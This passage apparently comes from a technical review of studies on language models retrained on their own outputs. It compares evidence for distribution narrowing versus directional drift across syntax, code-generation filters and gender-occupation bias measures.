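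Part of any measured separation comes from the seeds, so Liu and Han place a second equal-share chain on the path as a control and subtract its delay and departure. The control is placed at about generation 4.7 or 4.8 instead of 5, partly because the path ends there and no centroid can be placed beyond it.

They used this method to test what happens when one model writes most of the pool. The table gives results at generation 5, with two values where they ran two chains. In the conditions with human text, Phi-2 wrote half of the rest of the pool.

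| Condition | Displacement (thousandths) | Generations behind the control | Delay as a share of delay plus departure, beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 writes 50% | 66.5, 63.4 | 0.8, 1.3 | 54%, 57% |
| Phi-2 writes 90% | 38.7, 40.8 | 2.7, 2.5 | 72%, 64% |
| SmolLM2 writes 50% | 77.5, 75.0 | 0.1, 0.5 | 6%, 11% |
| Human text fills 25% | 53.3 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Human text fills 50% | 38.9 | 2.4 | 98% |

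The models moved almost the same distance when Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool as when human text filled half of it, so displacement alone barely distinguishes the two conditions. The human text only slowed the models along the equal-share route, whereas Phi-2's text also took them off it. With Phi-2's text, they departed from the route by over 7 thousandths more than the control did, compared with 0.2 thousandths more for the half-human pool.

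The other models ended farther from Phi-2 when it wrote 90% of the pool than when all the models wrote equal shares. With equal shares, their average distance from it fell from 13.5 to 7.0 thousandths in one chain and from 12.1 to 8.2 in the other. When Phi-2 wrote 90%, they ended 23.3 and 13.6 thousandths away. Phi-2 itself moved less than half as far in this condition as it did with equal shares, so it kept filling the pool with text typical of earlier generations. Liu and Han suggest that this slowed the other models. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the pool, it moved at its usual pace and the other models did not slow down.

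The departures show why a cosine toward a target needs a control before it is treated as evidence of steering. With Phi-2's share at 90%, the departures had cosines of 0.72 and 0.73 with the direction of Phi-2, but the cosines with the direction of another model were nearly as high, at 0.66 and 0.70. Even in the equal-share controls, the departures had cosines of 0.61 and 0.53 with the direction of one of the models. With the second encoder, the departures pointed most toward a model other than Phi-2.

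The length of the delay also depends on the measure. Liu and Han also estimated it from perplexity and from the function-word rate, by finding the generation at which the equal-share chain had the same value. With Phi-2 at 90%, the models were about two generations behind by perplexity, a shorter delay than the encoder gave. By function-word rate they were 1.2 and 0.7 generations behind, but two equal-share chains differed by 0.65 generations on that measure, so it could barely detect the delay.

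### Seventeen features of syntax and style

Averages over whole texts can hide opposite changes in different features. Ming Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, counted 17 features separately in the outputs of five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The study covers eleven generations, numbered 0 to 10. In each generation, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on all of them, and its weights carried over to the next.

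Before running the experiment, Liu gave every feature a "structural depth", which is the number of nested grammatical relations a sentence needs to contain that feature. Words such as "however" have a depth of 0, and a passive or a question has a depth of 2. Liu hypothesized that self-training removes deeper features faster. The table shows how the features' frequencies in GPT-2's outputs changed by generation 10.

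| Depth | Average change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25% | Discourse markers +126%, hedges +44%, exclamation marks −99% |
| 1 | −10% | Regular past tense +80%, semicolons −64% |
| 2 | −47% | Questions −92%, passives −56%, adverbial clauses +2% |
| 3 | −53% | Subjunctives −53% |

The averages fall steadily with depth, but each covers very few features. Depth 3 has only one feature and depth 0 has four, whose average would be +66% without exclamation marks. The classification is also debatable, since it puts regular past-tense verbs at depth 1 and irregular ones at depth 2. Ming Liu justifies this by the positions where irregular verbs tend to occur, and reports that the pooled result still holds when they are moved to depth 1.

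Liu tested the hypothesis with rank correlations between depth and rate of decline. The correlation was 0.37 for GPT-2 (p = 0.14) and between 0.50 and 0.71 for the other four models, where each was individually significant. Pooling all five models gave a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.23 when a feature's original frequency replaced depth. The 85 pooled data points are the same 17 features measured in each of the five models. Liu allowed for this by resampling in clusters and using a statistical model with nested effects, and the result remained significant. All five correlations are positive, so a two-sided sign test that counts each model once gives a p-value of 0.0625.

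As a control, Liu trained on a matched amount of human text and found a correlation of 0.04, which suggests that fine-tuning in general does not cause the pattern. However, with only 17 features, and treating the correlations as independent, 0.04 differs from GPT-2's 0.37 by less than one standard error. It differs from Pythia-2.8B's 0.71 by about two standard errors, so that comparison is more persuasive.

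### Which syntactic changes were contraction

The best evidence of contraction in Ming Liu's study is the drop in self-perplexity, a model's perplexity on its own outputs. GPT-2's self-perplexity rose from 41.2 to 44.5 in the first generation, then fell to 13.1 by generation 10. If the outputs were unaltered samples from the model, self-perplexity would be the exponential of the model's entropy per token, and the net fall from 41.2 to 13.1 would equal a loss of 1.15 nats per token. This is only an approximation because Liu sampled with a temperature of 0.9, truncation and a mild repetition penalty, but a change this large makes it likely that the model's distribution narrowed.

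The base model used questions and exclamation marks regularly enough to count, but the later model rarely produced either. This also suggests narrowing, because the later model covered less of the original range.

The increase in discourse markers is harder to classify. It moves the average text toward a more essay-like style, but the base model already wrote some texts with many markers, and the average would rise if the model stopped writing the others. If the number of markers per text has a standard deviation equal to its mean, a rise of 126% is 1.26 standard deviations. Under the earlier limit on how far losses can move an average, losses alone could produce that rise only if at least 61% of the base model's outputs had disappeared. A contraction that large is possible given the fall in self-perplexity, so feature counts cannot show whether the outputs moved or only narrowed. Measuring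 the texts' precision against the base model's texts, or scoring them with the base model, would be more informative.

Some complexity scores rose while these structures disappeared. The average depth of GPT-2's sentence trees increased by 45%, the number of embedded clauses per sentence by 33%, and the type-token ratio in 100-word windows by 10%. A researcher who reported only these three scores could have described the outputs as richer.

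### Code models and the effect of filters

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* compares several filters on four code-writing models over five generations. In each generation, a filter chose 5,000 of the model's programs for the next round of training, except in one condition, which had no filter. Two filters applied fixed rules, one keeping programs that compiled and the other keeping programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. With the other two, the model judged its own programs, either by their perplexity or by how much more likely it was to label them "good" than "bad".

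The study defines a measure of contraction and a measure of change between generations, both based on the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The first is covariance concentration, the ratio between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues. The second is subspace drift, a change in the main directions along which the outputs vary. If $P_t$ projects onto the $k$ most important directions in generation $t$, the similarity between successive generations is

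$$\frac1k\operatorname{tr}(P_tP_{t+1}),$$

which is 1 if the directions stay the same and 0 if they are all perpendicular to the old ones.

Subspace drift can detect changes that centroid displacement and total variance don't. When technical and chatty forecasts replaced the optimistic and pessimistic ones described earlier, the centroid and total variance stayed the same. With $k=1$, the similarity between the old and new subspaces would be 0. But like total variance, subspace drift doesn't detect a shift common to all outputs.

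The study derives concentration from a simplified model in which each round of training multiplies the standard deviation along direction $i$ by a constant $a_i$. After $t$ rounds, the ratio between the variances along the first two directions has grown by a factor of $(a_1/a_2)^{2t}$. If the two variances start equal and the constants are 1 and 0.9, the ratio reaches 8.2 after ten rounds and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1.4.

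This derivation shows the effect of unequal constants but does not show that real training has them. Variance can also become more concentrated without shrinking overall. With constants of 1.1 and 1, for example, the ratio between the variances grows and the total variance increases. The experiments do not settle the matter because they report test scores, error rates and the share of programs that passed each filter, but not the eigenvalues or subspaces.

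The scores fell in every condition. The table gives the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with unit tests.

| Model | Start | No filter, generation 5 | Compiles | Labels itself good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.122 |

For the fourth model, Code Llama-7B, the compile filter gave the best result on this test, 0.171 compared with 0.134 without a filter, though both were below the starting score of 0.287. On a second test, MBPP+, the same filter gave 0.090, much worse than the 0.214 without a filter.

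We can't tell from these falls, or from a rise in loss, whether the outputs narrowed or moved. The scores also didn't fall steadily. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on MBPP+ fell from 0.582 to 0.267 and then 0.066, rose to 0.082 and then 0.132, and fell back to 0.082. Only two of the four pairs of successive changes had the same sign, although the score fell by 0.500 overall.

Error types show more clearly how a filter moves outputs. Without a filter, the share of programs that ran, or failed only because a library was missing, fell from 55% at generation 1 to 35% at generation 5. With the compile filter, the share was 88% at generation 1 and 89% at generation 10. The filter seems to have had its full effect on this share after one round, so changes between later generations would not show that effect even though the filter was still operating.

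The mathematics of filtering explains why. If the model writes program $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and the filter accepts it with probability $r(c)$, the accepted programs follow

$$q(c)=\frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,r(c')}.$$

Once the filter accepts everything the model writes with the same probability, $r$ cancels and $q$ equals $p$, so the filter no longer changes the distribution. This can happen with a fixed rule because the outputs satisfy the rule. When a model judges its own programs, it can also happen because the model's standards have drifted along with its outputs. In either case, only earlier generations show which way the filter moved the distribution.

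### Bias that grew in one direction

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked a change with an obvious direction: how much more or less strongly a model associated gender with occupation. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five generations on biographies it had written. In one chain, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography. In another, it wrote new biographies when given three human examples. In both chains, each generation started from the previous generation's weights.

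Two of the several bias measures used show the difference between signed and unsigned measures. The likelihood gap is the signed difference in how well the model predicts biographies of men and women. The equal-opportunity gap compares how often the model identifies the correct profession for men and for women. It squares the difference for each profession and averages the results, so it shows how large the differences are but not which gender they favour.

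| Generation | Likelihood gap, continued | Likelihood gap, new | Equal-opportunity gap, continued | Equal-opportunity gap, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.093 | −0.093 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | −0.097 | −0.096 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | −0.102 | −0.100 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | −0.104 | −0.103 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | −0.106 | −0.106 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | −0.106 | −0.106 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The likelihood gap never reversed in either chain and changed by the same amount in both. Directed movement would produce this pattern, but there were only two chains, and both started from the same trained model. The change over five generations of self-training was also small, about a quarter of the earlier change from training on human biographies, which moved the gap from −0.038 to −0.093.

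The equal-opportunity gap rose in the first chain but rose and fell in the second. The fall may reflect a loss of ability rather than greater fairness, because a model that guesses treats men and women alike. In the second chain, the model's accuracy at identifying professions dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

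Proskurina and colleagues describe bias as growing while perplexity was still improving, but they calculated perplexity on the text used to train each generation, most of which the model had written. Perplexity fell from 13.6 to 10.6 between generations 1 and 5 in the first chain and from 13.9 to 11.3 in the second. Like the self-perplexity of GPT-2, this drop is better evidence of narrowing than of improvement.

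In their tests of sampling settings, both ways of generating biographies had nearly the same lexical diversity as human writing at a temperature of 0.9. However, the newly written biographies were consistently farther from the human ones in embedding space than those generated the other way, as measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of points must move to match another.

### Where the studies agree

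All four studies found changes well beyond narrowing around a fixed centre. The syntax study and the bias study also have good evidence of narrowing, since self-perplexity fell in both. Perplexity rose greatly in the eight-model study, but this is compatible with the other results because an outside model calculated it. A chain that narrows while moving away from ordinary prose could show both falling self-perplexity and rising perplexity under an outside model.

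The studies also suggest that the procedure around the model strongly influences which way its outputs move. Removing two decoding penalties reversed the trend in function words, a compile filter changed the types of error within one generation, and a different way of prompting for biographies changed how the equal-opportunity gap developed.

The evidence on adding human data is mixed. It slowed the eight models' drift when it made up a quarter or half of the pool. In one test in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, replacing 5% of the training programs with fresh, verified code did not help. The model kept 18% of its starting score after five generations, compared with 25% when it trained only on its own filtered programs and 36% when it trained on unfiltered ones. The 5% share may have been too small, but the two studies also measured different outcomes, one the speed of drift and the other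 test scores.

The table lists the evidence from each study and the measure that would add most to it.

| Study | Evidence of displacement | Evidence of contraction | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Centroids, with two chains that agree | None with penalties; repetition without them | Total variance of each model's outputs |
| Ming Liu | More discourse markers and hedges | Lower self-perplexity, few questions | Precision or perplexity under the base model |
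| *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* | Changed error types | Derived from a simplified model | Measured eigenvalues and centroids |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Likelihood gap that never reversed | Lower perplexity on generated text | Spread of the biographies in each generation |

Most of these additions would need no further training, only the texts or embeddings from each generation and, for the perplexity, the base model.
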